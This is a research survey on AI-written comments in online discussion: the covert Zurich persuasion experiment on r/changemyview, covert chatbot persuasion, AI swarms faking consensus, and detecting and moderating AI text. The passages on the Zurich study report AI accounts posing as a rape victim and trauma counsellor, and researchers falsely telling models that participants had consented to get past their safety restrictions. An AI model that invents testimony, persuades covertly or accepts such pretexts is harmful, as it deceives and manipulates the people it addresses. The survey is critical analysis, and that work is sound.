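The best-known attempt to measure persuasion by undisclosed AI comments took place on r/changemyview, where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind, even partly, can award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts there that posted AI-written comments as if they came from ordinary users. The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, summarised their results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

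The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had estimated from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had trained on past comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system generated 16 drafts, and a language model compared them in pairs until one was left. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the accounts usually posted them about 15 minutes after the system picked up the post.

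The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, given only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, also given personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

No post was randomly assigned to receive a human reply, so the experiment can only compare the three kinds of AI comment with each other. The abstract's comparison with human comments, which puts the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive, is observational. Personal details made no detectable difference, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points. Training on the community's own successful comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive.

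The human baseline covers all ordinary comments that replied directly to a post, including hasty ones and repeats of earlier replies. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, and the median AI comment in the archive that moderators later released was 226 words long. The researchers checked that timing, topic and readability did not explain the gap, but they report no check for length. Their comparison with experienced users is fairer. Among people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year and had earned at least 30 deltas before that, about 96% had a lower success rate than the AI that saw only the post. Experienced users also choose which posts to answer, which should help them.

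Dropping deleted posts could also have inflated the result, if people who delete their posts rarely award deltas first. With three groups of about equal size, the 478 remaining posts produced roughly 70 deltas. If the 583 discarded posts had produced none, the AI success rate would fall from about 15% to 6.6%, still more than twice the baseline. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. The comment total exceeds the number of posts in the study, so it must include follow-up replies or comments on other posts.

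*We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) also objects that the researchers did not control for bots and trolls or for how deltas work, and that the AI may have been persuading other AI. Bots could explain the gap only if they wrote many of the posts and awarded deltas to AI comments much more readily than to human ones. The objection about deltas is stronger, because people award them in public to someone who has just made an effort for them, and nobody asked the posters a week later what they believed.

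Another problem is that the AI invented identities and personal experiences. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label the 1,532 comments in the archive. It found that 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma, and 65% appealed to personal experience. A person who invented a career as a trauma counsellor might also earn more deltas than an honest commenter. The Zurich result therefore combines the effect of AI writing with the effect of made-up testimony, and the data can't separate them.

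Some of the other labels are less informative. Jaidka and Ahmed report that 46% of comments targeted an identity, but their examples include a mention of "teenagers" in general, which doesn't show that the AI tailored its reply to the poster. They also find that the AI disagreed more and cited outside sources more often than people on the forum do, but their figures for people come from earlier studies of other threads, and a 226-word comment has more room for citations than a short one.

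### The ethical objections and the researchers' reply

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and nobody had consented to take part. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Gilbert, the AskHistorians moderator, thought it had damaged a place where people go to have their minds changed.

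Alpert and Adams add that the researchers falsely told the models that participants had given informed consent, to get around the models' safety restrictions. They also say the researchers did not ask for ethical approval when they switched from arguments based on values to replies based on personal details.

The researchers replied that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. They had read every comment before it was posted, and the people concerned had asked for arguments against their own views. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but considered the question important enough to justify it. In an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, they argue that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". This does not address the main complaint, which was about the false identities and the lack of consent.

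The university first defended the work as important and low-risk, although it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. That advice was not binding. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologized more fully and decided not to publish.

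People behave differently if they know which comments come from an AI, but researchers can ask them to join a study and accept some deception without revealing what it will be. The researchers could also have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they often help researchers. The moderators might well have refused, but this doesn't justify going ahead without asking.

The episode was also a small test of detection. The researchers report that users never raised concerns that the comments were AI-written. But Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and a spokesperson told Research Live that it had identified most of them before the experiment became public.

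### How persuasive AI can be in conversation

Controlled experiments avoid the problem with the Zurich baseline by randomly assigning people to an AI or a human persuader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The average shifts relative to that group were:

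| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Laypeople selected in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the researchers paid them to prepare. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. After accounting for chance, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI.

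The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

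An AI account that writes brief comments on a forum loses much of its advantage over experts, but it rarely competes with experts, and even the slowed-down AI was about twice as persuasive as ordinary people. The Zurich comments show that an operator can avoid the limit on a forum that tolerates long replies.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, participants could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

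### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in such experiments have agreed to discuss a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant, gave participants four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

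The first group used a version with a hidden instruction to argue, whenever the subject fitted naturally, against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The second and third groups used a normal version, but the third also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
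|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point figure has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on support could be zero. The shift on the full attitude scale was only just statistically significant in the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues had planned.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, the subject had come up with only a third of the people the assistant was supposed to persuade, so the researchers added suggested questions and economic news to everyone's version. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject.

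Lack of exposure only partly explains the hidden instruction's smaller effect. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for people who received an argument because of the hidden instruction, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to bring up the subject received more arguments but were no more persuaded.

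Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions right after it. Only 24% of the people who completed the final survey had an opening for a covert argument within a day of it. Among them, receiving arguments had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations. People who talk about the economy on a given day may differ from others, so the comparison is not clean, but the result fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The true gap between the two methods is therefore probably smaller than ten to one if the aim is a lasting change.

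The hidden instruction also led people in the covert group to rate the assistant as slightly more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, so they may have been more alert than usual. The design also shows that researchers can hide the persuasion itself from people who have agreed to take part.

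### Why a public thread may differ from a private chat

The covert chatbot's main obstacle was that it had to wait for someone to mention the right subject. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concern elections or voting. Such conversations are easy to find on a political forum, and an AI account can search for threads about basic income and reply only there. In this respect, a forum thread is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. r/changemyview is an extreme case because its users ask to have their minds changed.

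In other respects, persuasion is harder in a thread. Most readers see one comment and move on, without a 14-minute exchange in which the AI answers their doubts. Other users can also point out a false claim in a reply, which can't happen in a private chat. But a comment can have many readers. Suppose 2,000 people read a comment and it moves each of them by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. The total shift is 200 points, about the same as from fifteen of the AI conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. Nobody has measured whether a typical comment moves its readers by 0.1 points, and detecting such a small effect would require a very large sample.

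Users of a chatbot also know that they are talking to an AI, while readers of an undisclosed AI comment think a person wrote it. This difference matters a lot for testimony such as "I lived on a basic income for two years", but it may matter little for an argument that readers can check themselves.

Finally, a company that secretly steers its chatbot risks losing customers, but someone caught running AI accounts on a forum loses some accounts and can create more. They can also make many accounts appear to agree with each other, which a single chatbot can't do.

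### Can AI accounts fake a consensus?

In a 2026 *Science* paper on malicious AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues warn that coordinated AI accounts could fabricate a consensus. No single comment has to be persuasive, because readers judge a view's popularity partly by how many commenters seem to hold it. Older bot networks repeated the same text, which readers and platforms could notice, but a language model can give each account its own wording, history and reasons, so the accounts look like separate people.

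*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) summarises two older ideas from psychology and communication research about how people respond to an apparent majority. In a classic experiment on peer pressure, people often went along with a unanimous group that was clearly wrong. According to the "spiral of silence" theory, people who believe they are in the minority speak up less, which makes their side look even smaller. A false majority could therefore become a real majority of the visible comments, because the people who disagree stop posting.

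The peer-pressure experiment also gives reason for doubt, because a single dissenter greatly reduced conformity. Open forums usually have dissenters, so an operator would have to outnumber them convincingly or drive them away, and either would be harder than filling an empty thread.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a direct way to study group pressure. In a group chat, 127 participants each discussed policy preferences and factual statements with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, two agreed with the participant and one dissented. Participants reported their opinion and confidence before and after each of four rounds of chat. This design can show whether a unanimous group of agents moves people more than a lone dissenter does. It can't test whether readers misjudge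 what the majority thinks, because participants reported their own views and did not estimate how many people in the wider community agree.

To test that, researchers could copy a real thread about a housing plan and poll the forum's members. Suppose 40% support the plan. The researchers would then show consenting participants the thread with zero, five or twenty added AI-written comments in favour. They would ask participants to guess what share of members support the plan, and to say whether they support it themselves and whether they would post their honest view. If the guesses rose from 40% to 55% with twenty added comments, while participants' own views stayed the same, the AI comments would have created a false impression of agreement.

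The evidence so far covers only parts of the argument. The Zurich accounts passed as people and won deltas, but they replied to individual posts and did not work together to create a majority. In the UK vaping consultation, automated responses would have reversed the apparent result if officials had counted them, but they contained no AI-written text and no readers saw them. No experiment covered here has placed a coordinated group of undisclosed AI accounts in a public discussion and measured whether people misjudged the majority or fell silent, so the size of this plausible danger is unknown.

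### Experiments with AI in group discussions

Vuk and colleagues tested whether an AI participant could broaden a discussion. In two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, groups of four or five discussed for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot named Alex compared the conversation with a list of arguments the researchers had compiled from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it raised an argument nobody had mentioned. The bot appeared as an ordinary participant in some groups and as a moderator in others, and in the second experiment some groups saw a label identifying it as AI.

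| Groups | Distinct arguments, first experiment | Distinct arguments, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| "Alex" | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| "Alex (Moderator)" | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| "Alex (AI Participant)" | – | 16.4 |
| "Alex (AI Moderator)" | – | 16.6 |

The plain "Alex" condition is the closest to undisclosed AI participation on a forum. In the first experiment, people in these groups each mentioned more distinct arguments than people in groups without the bot. In the second experiment, only the moderator versions had a clear effect. Labelling the bot as AI did not significantly change the number of arguments. If that is generally true, an operator who wants to broaden a discussion has little reason to hide the AI.

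The bot did not make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people in most of the groups with the bot felt that the discussion represented different perspectives less well, even though it contained more arguments. They may have felt that the bot was taking up space in a short conversation, but the experiment did not test this.

These results do not mean that AI comments usually broaden discussions, because Alex chose at random from the arguments on a balanced list that were missing from the discussion. A campaign account would repeat the arguments for its own side, and many people who ask the same model for a comment may all receive the same few points.

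*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this kind of similarity, though not from a political discussion. Randomly paired players described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. They repeated this with new partners for 40 rounds. The researchers replaced 0% to 75% of the players with AI agents and measured how similar the final descriptions were.

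| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 8% higher than with no agents |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 0.725 |

A few agents helped the group agree on a human description. With more agents, people and agents favored different descriptions. When agents made up 75% of the group, it agreed again, but on the agents' description. Human-led groups used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while agent-led groups used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". When a third of the players were agents, they contributed 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary.

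The agents had this influence partly because they started out much more alike than the people. They also changed their descriptions less in the early rounds, so people moved toward them. No operator had told the agents to coordinate, which supports the worry that unrelated AI accounts could distort a discussion just because they use similar models.

But the game rewarded agreement on a description, and participants had no reason to care which description was chosen. People are less likely to give up a view on abortion than a description such as "rabbit". The percentages also can't be treated as thresholds for forums, because the results varied with the model used. A group with one third agents reached a similarity of 0.725 with a smaller model and 0.534 with the larger one.

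### Did ChatGPT make r/politics more polarized and more polite?

Experiments with small groups can't show how a whole forum changes. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such a change using 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They measured the change from the three months before ChatGPT's release to the three months after it, then subtracted the change between the same months a year earlier. This removes seasonal changes if the two years would have followed the same pattern without ChatGPT.

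Wang and colleagues scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with speeches in the US Congress, where Democrats used "gun violence" more often and Republicans used "illegal immigrants" more often. After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning users moved further left and those by conservative-leaning users moved further right, each by 0.003. They describe this as enough to move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, which is possible only because most scores are close together.

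Hostility and toxicity both fell. The toxicity score, which predicts the share of human raters who would call a comment toxic, fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173, or roughly 1%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the polarization to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. To test this, they used a 2019 detector that estimates the probability that a human wrote each comment, and labeled comments in the lowest 30% of scores "LLM-assisted". They found that these comments leaned toward the slant of whatever they replied to more than other comments did.

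This rule labels 30% of comments as AI-assisted whatever the true share is, even if it is zero. If the cut-off was set on the whole sample, many of the labelled comments must predate ChatGPT, because three quarters of the study period came before its release. The average comment had a human probability of 28.6%, so the detector rated typical human comments as more likely to come from a machine. The average comment was also 34 words long, which gives a detector little text to analyse.

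Using a strict threshold, La Cava and colleagues never flagged more than 1.28% of long comments in r/politics in any month. Even if the true share in those first three months was as high as 3% and the rule caught every AI-assisted comment, nine out of ten comments in the "LLM-assisted" group would still be entirely human. Wang and colleagues argue that random errors average out over millions of comments. But random errors would make the two groups look more alike, and the errors here are probably not random, because the low-scoring comments were also longer and more predictable. A longer reply has more room to repeat phrases from the post. Someone who writes "gun violence" while arguing against a liberal post would move toward the post's slant without agreeing with it.

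Wang and colleagues note that their conclusions hold whether 10% or 50% of comments are counted as AI-assisted. But a pattern that persists when half of all comments are counted may reflect predictable writing in general, whether or not AI was used.

The rise in polarization does not depend on the 30% rule, but its size is hard to explain by early use of ChatGPT. If 3% of comments were AI-assisted and they caused the whole average shift of 0.003, those comments would have had to shift by an average of 0.1 each. That is more than 30 times the size of a shift that would already move a median comment into the most extreme 30%. Users who posted less often changed the most and also began writing longer, more predictable comments, which is consistent with AI use. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates three weeks, six months and a year earlier and found no similar polarization,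 but this can't rule out another cause that began in December 2022.

The fall in hostility has a similar problem. It also appeared in comments that the rule classed as human, which Wang and colleagues interpret as people adapting to more polite surroundings. A calmer news period after the November 2022 midterm elections could have had the same effect. The study is therefore decent evidence that the forum's language changed slightly, but weak evidence that AI-written comments caused the change. It also measures only what people posted, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that posts don't show whether people's beliefs changed.

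### Are people leaving?

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Kyrychenko (2025), in *What is AI slop?*, write that social media users are leaving for invite-only communities because of AI-generated content. They worry that this will deepen divisions, because such communities tend to attract like-minded people. The claim is plausible, but they give no figures on how many people have left or why.

To test whether AI text drives people away, researchers would have to follow accounts that were active before ChatGPT and compare how many stopped posting in forums with different amounts of AI text. Counting posts wouldn't be enough, because AI-written posts could replace those of people who left. The comparison could still mislead, since a forum already in decline might attract AI spam because its moderators had left. A sudden ban on AI text in some forums but not in similar ones would provide a better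 comparison.

Asking people whether they plan to leave is not enough either. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people in the covert group were less inclined to keep using the assistant but sent about as many messages as the others. However, they were paid for a minimum number of conversations, which gave them a reason to stay that forum users don't have. Readers who suspect that comments are AI-written may also withdraw, even if they are wrong.

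### AI-written Community Notes on X

The best field evidence of a benefit comes from AI text that platforms label. On X, users can propose Community Notes, which are short, sourced notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. X now also lets developers run AI writers, whose notes are labeled.

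Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran such a writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X, then wrote a note if it found enough evidence. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

Raters judged notes "helpful" (counted as 1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and left-leaning raters favoured them by a similar amount. Among right-leaning raters, the difference was only about 0.01, so the claim that AI notes did better across the political spectrum is true mainly of the centre and left. Raters also described the AI notes as less biased and better sourced.

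Even so, X publicly showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human notes (18%), partly because AI writers can respond only after enough users have flagged a post. Where a post had both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, and X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had a higher average score than the human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18), but the difference in how many would have qualified for public display was not statistically significant.

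Li and Bakker built the system they were testing, and its results may not apply to other AI writers. Raters judged whether notes were helpful, but a helpful rating doesn't show that a note was accurate or changed anyone's mind. A note that corrects a fact is easier to check than a comment that argues for a policy. Within those limits, the test is evidence that AI can contribute useful text to a public discussion without pretending to be a person.

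## What suspicion of AI authorship does to a discussion

Suspicion of AI authorship can harm a discussion even if people wrote every comment in it. A reader who thinks a chatbot wrote a comment may ignore a sincere argument, or accuse the writer instead of replying to it. The writer then has to defend their authorship, and nobody answers the argument.

*PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help for mental health forums, uses the term "authorship spillover" for doubt that spreads to comments written without AI. One participant expected people who ask for support to wonder whether anyone had really read their post. There is some experimental evidence for this prediction. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Participants had less trust in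 hosts they suspected of using AI, but only when they believed that the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing, as posts on a forum in 2026 are. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports a similar effect with summaries of research, where a lack of information about AI use often made readers suspicious of text that people had written alone.

AI editing may have little effect on trust if readers don't suspect it. Joos and colleagues had 214 people rate LinkedIn posts without mentioning AI. Trustworthiness ratings for AI-edited and human-written posts differed by 0.016 points on a five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. But participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI rated the edited ones lower.

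### How well people spot AI text

The same participants then judged whether a human had written each post without AI. Each participant saw three AI-edited posts and one human-written post.

| Type of post | Called AI | Called human | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-edited | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Human-written | 22% | 67% | 10% |

Participants were right in 49% of their 856 answers. Someone who always answered "AI" would have been right 75% of the time. Asking the model not to sound like AI didn't help hide the editing. Participants recognised 45% of the posts edited with that instruction and 39% of those edited with a plain request to refine the text.

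With these error rates, most accusations would be false on a forum where AI text is rare. If 20 of 1,000 comments were AI-edited, readers would suspect about nine of them, along with about 220 of the human-written ones. Even if people accused someone only when they felt sure, there would be about 50 false accusations and at most nine correct ones, because participants called 5% of the human posts "definitely" AI. The rates may differ for forum comments, since the researchers used only six original posts and asked participants to look for AI.

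Other academic tests have also found that most people are poor at recognising AI-written text. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), participants identified bot posts in a social media discussion with 42% accuracy. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) tested people on advice about diabetes and back pain, and found that neither training nor having the condition made them better at telling who had written it. People may not realise how often they are wrong. Most survey respondents in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) felt able to recognise AI-generated content, but the people interviewed often struggled to do so.

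People who use language models a lot can identify AI writing much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired annotators to judge whether 300 articles were AI-written and explain their verdicts. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. But an article contains far more evidence than a two-sentence reply, and a forum user who makes an accusation usually relies on their own judgment rather than a majority vote of experts.

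Practice can also make people more suspicious. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied r/RealOrAI, where Reddit users judge together whether images and videos are real. The community was right 72% of the time, but it tended to call real media AI-generated, and this bias grew over the year.

### Accusations on Hacker News and Reddit

*That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) is the largest study of public accusations of AI use. It analysed 25 million comments posted on Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. Miklian and Katsos had a language model judge a sample of 7,500 accusations, and they classified 300 confirmed ones by what the accuser was doing, such as mocking the writer. They also compared comments that had drawn an accusation with similar comments that had not.

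The share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites. "Slop" made up 94% of these insults. The tone shifted from mockery towards gatekeeping (policing what belongs on the site) and protest about wider conditions.

A tenfold rise in this share does not mean there were ten times as many accusations. In 2023, people may have made the same complaint by writing "ChatGPT wrote this". "AI slop" was also becoming a common expression. Li and Banks (2026) report in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* that Cambridge Dictionary added an AI-related definition of "slop" in June 2025. They analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments, mostly about images and video, and found that users disagree about what counts as slop and use the word to judge quality. Some people who call a comment slop may therefore mean that it is bad, whether or not AI wrote it.

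Miklian and Katsos tracked older words for insincerity, such as "shill" and "astroturf", to check whether people had just become more suspicious generally, and found no similar rise. This is useful evidence, but both words suggest hidden promotion, so they are a poor comparison for complaints about bad writing. A word such as "lazy" would have been better. People may also have switched from "shill" to "slop" for the same kind of comment.

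Miklian and Katsos measured features of prose that differ statistically between AI and human text. Surprisingly, these features did not predict which human-written comments drew accusations. If readers were good at noticing AI-like prose, they should at least have wrongly accused the people who write most like a model.

### Accused books from before ChatGPT

Accusations that recent comments were written by AI are usually impossible to disprove, but a book's publication date can disprove such an accusation. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model flagged 38 of the reviews (4.4%) as alleging AI authorship. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The reviewer of the 2019 book wrote in 2025 that it "read like copied from ChatGPT".

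Dibia interprets such reviews as complaints about formulaic writing. Of the 36 flagged reviews that clearly made an accusation, seven gave no evidence, eight pointed mainly to prose style, and seven pointed mainly to shallow content. The flagged reviews also complained more about content and presentation than other critical reviews did.

Some accusations had better support. Eight books drew accusations from two or more reviewers, who for four of them cited evidence such as AI-generated images or an author who didn't seem to exist. Accusations were also much more common where AI authorship was possible. By Dibia's figures, the model flagged about 5.5% of reviews of books from 2023 or later, compared with 1.3% for older books. The comparison exaggerates readers' accuracy, because some reviews of the older books probably date from before ChatGPT.

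### Has accusation become gatekeeping?

Miklian and Katsos conclude that people now use accusations of AI authorship to police who seems authentic and to signal group membership, and that these accusations don't screen out AI text. They add that better detection technology can't solve this, because accusers increasingly have aims other than identifying AI.

Their comparison of accused and unaccused comments supports the first half of this claim better than the second. Accusations that don't match AI-like prose are poor evidence of AI use. But people who sincerely try to spot AI and do it badly would produce the same result as people who don't care whether the accusation is true. The 300 classified accusations are more direct evidence of motive, although motive is hard to infer from a comment that may contain little more than "AI slop". If accusers are sincere, a reliable detector could change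 their minds.

Readers may also notice things that the study did not measure, such as a comment that uses ordinary vocabulary but misses the point of the question, or an account that posted ten similar replies that morning. Such evidence influenced people who checked Twitter accounts with Botometer, a public tool that scores how automated an account looks. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed over a million of these checks from 2020 to 2023. People tended to check accounts during unusually active periods. Handles ending in a long string of digits, a popular stereotype of bots, were only slightly more common among checked accounts than among others (9.6% versus 8.8%). Accounts that drew suspicion from many people had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them.

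Private checks may be more sincere than public accusations, because nobody gains status from a check that others can't see. Elmas cites earlier Twitter research that fits the gatekeeping claim. It found that people increasingly called others bots in public to discredit them in political arguments.

Style can raise suspicion if the difference is large enough. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports three experiments that included texts rewritten with rarer synonyms and wordier sentences. In all three, participants were more likely to think that AI had written these versions. The absence of a similar effect on Hacker News and Reddit could mean that real comments differ less in style, or that whether people post an accusation depends mostly on something else, such as whether they dislike the comment.

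Using a language model as judge adds some uncertainty. If someone writes "AI slop" below a link, the model has to determine whether they mean the article, its illustration or another user's comment. Dibia's similar method was quite accurate. He checked 50 reviews for claims of AI authorship himself, and his labels matched the model's on 49, though two of the 38 flagged reviews turned out to contain no such claim. Reviews are longer than most accusations on forums, so they are easier to classify. Errors of this size could not produce a tenfold rise, but they could obscure the difference between accused and unaccused comments.

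A stronger test of gatekeeping would examine whom people accuse. If newcomers and people with unpopular views drew more accusations than regulars who wrote in the same style, the difference would be hard to explain as the result of honest attempts at detection.

### The people accused

On AskHistorians, accusations of AI use are rising. The forum does get AI-powered bots, but Gilbert writes that they are rarely the ones accused. One of the accused was a famous historian and longtime participant in the community. Gilbert has also noticed that many of the accused English learners come from former Commonwealth countries.

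WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a deaf writer named Campbell, whom Reddit users have repeatedly accused of being AI, usually without giving a reason. She had great difficulty communicating as a child and relied on writing. She suspects they accuse her because she writes well. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor falsely accused over emails and an autistic student whose own professor accused her. The student thought her "formulaic" style might resemble AI writing. These cases show that the harm is real but not how common it is, because people who were never accused have no reason to tell a reporter. A detector may not clear the writer either, since some detectors have wrongly flagged non-native writers more often than native ones.

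AskHistorians removes all public accusations of AI authorship. This protects the accused from a public argument, but moderators still have to decide whether the suspicion is right. Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the community after moderators wrongly flagged their writing as AI-generated, even though the forum allows some AI use and lets people appeal.

### What enforcement asks of moderators

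For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Travis Lloyd, Joseph Reagle and Mor Naaman interviewed 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023. They looked for moderators of communities that restricted AI content, so the interviews can't show how moderators in general feel about such content. AI models at the time also made more obvious mistakes than current ones do.

Nine moderators thought that AI content fell below their community's standards, for example because it was vague or didn't answer the question. Ten worried about its effect on relationships between members. A moderator of r/changemyview said that arguing against a view ChatGPT wrote does nothing to change the poster's own view. Another moderator said that the mere possibility of AI text leads users to accuse each other, which he considered a form of incivility. On r/Zelda, arguments about AI art filled many comment sections.

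Enforcement takes time because moderators have to read all of an AI answer that someone can paste in within seconds. Twelve moderators looked for telltale language, six considered the user's history, four looked for factual errors, and four relied on knowing how people in the community usually write. Six had pasted posts into detectors, but when r/WritingPrompts tried one, it flagged every poem. Seven got help from ordinary members, which reduces the moderators' work but encourages the accusations that AskHistorians removes.

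Seven moderators believed that AI content had declined after they introduced rules against it. They had no independent way to check this, and posters may instead have become better at hiding their use of AI. Most of the moderators trusted their detection methods and seemed unaware that these methods could be biased against some groups.

### Removing a person or leaving AI text

Let q be the probability that a suspected comment is AI-written, R the harm of removing a person's comment by mistake, and L the harm of leaving an AI-written one in place. Removing the comment does less harm on average than leaving it if

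q > R / (R + L)

If wrongly removing a person's comment is nine times as bad as leaving an AI-written one, a moderator should be more than 90% sure a comment is AI-written before removing it. In the earlier example with 50 false accusations and nine correct ones, q is about 15%. Removing the accused comments makes sense only if leaving an AI-written comment is more than five and a half times as bad as removing a person's.

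The harms depend on the forum. In a support group, telling someone that their account of a bereavement looks AI-written could be cruel, while a bland AI-written message of sympathy may do little damage. Leaving AI text in place does more harm on AskHistorians. Gilbert explains that Reddit's voting system favours early answers, so a quick AI answer with false information can collect votes while an expert is still writing. A moderator of r/news was less worried about a post that stays up for a few hours than about accounts that use AI comments to look legitimate before trying to sway opinion.

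Moderators can often avoid the question of authorship. AskHistorians removes every answer that isn't thorough, so its moderators can take down a shallow AI answer without accusing anyone of using AI. This doesn't work for a moving personal story or a competent argument, because the only possible objection to either is that a model wrote it.

Banning an account does more harm than removing a comment if the moderators are wrong, so it requires stronger evidence. Moderators can usually gather more evidence by waiting. On r/explainlikeimfive they may watch a suspected user for a while before deciding, and on r/changemyview they always try to talk to the user first. Waiting allows a few more AI-written comments if the suspicion was right, and makes more work for the moderators in either case.

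## Which way AI-written text leans when the subject is AI

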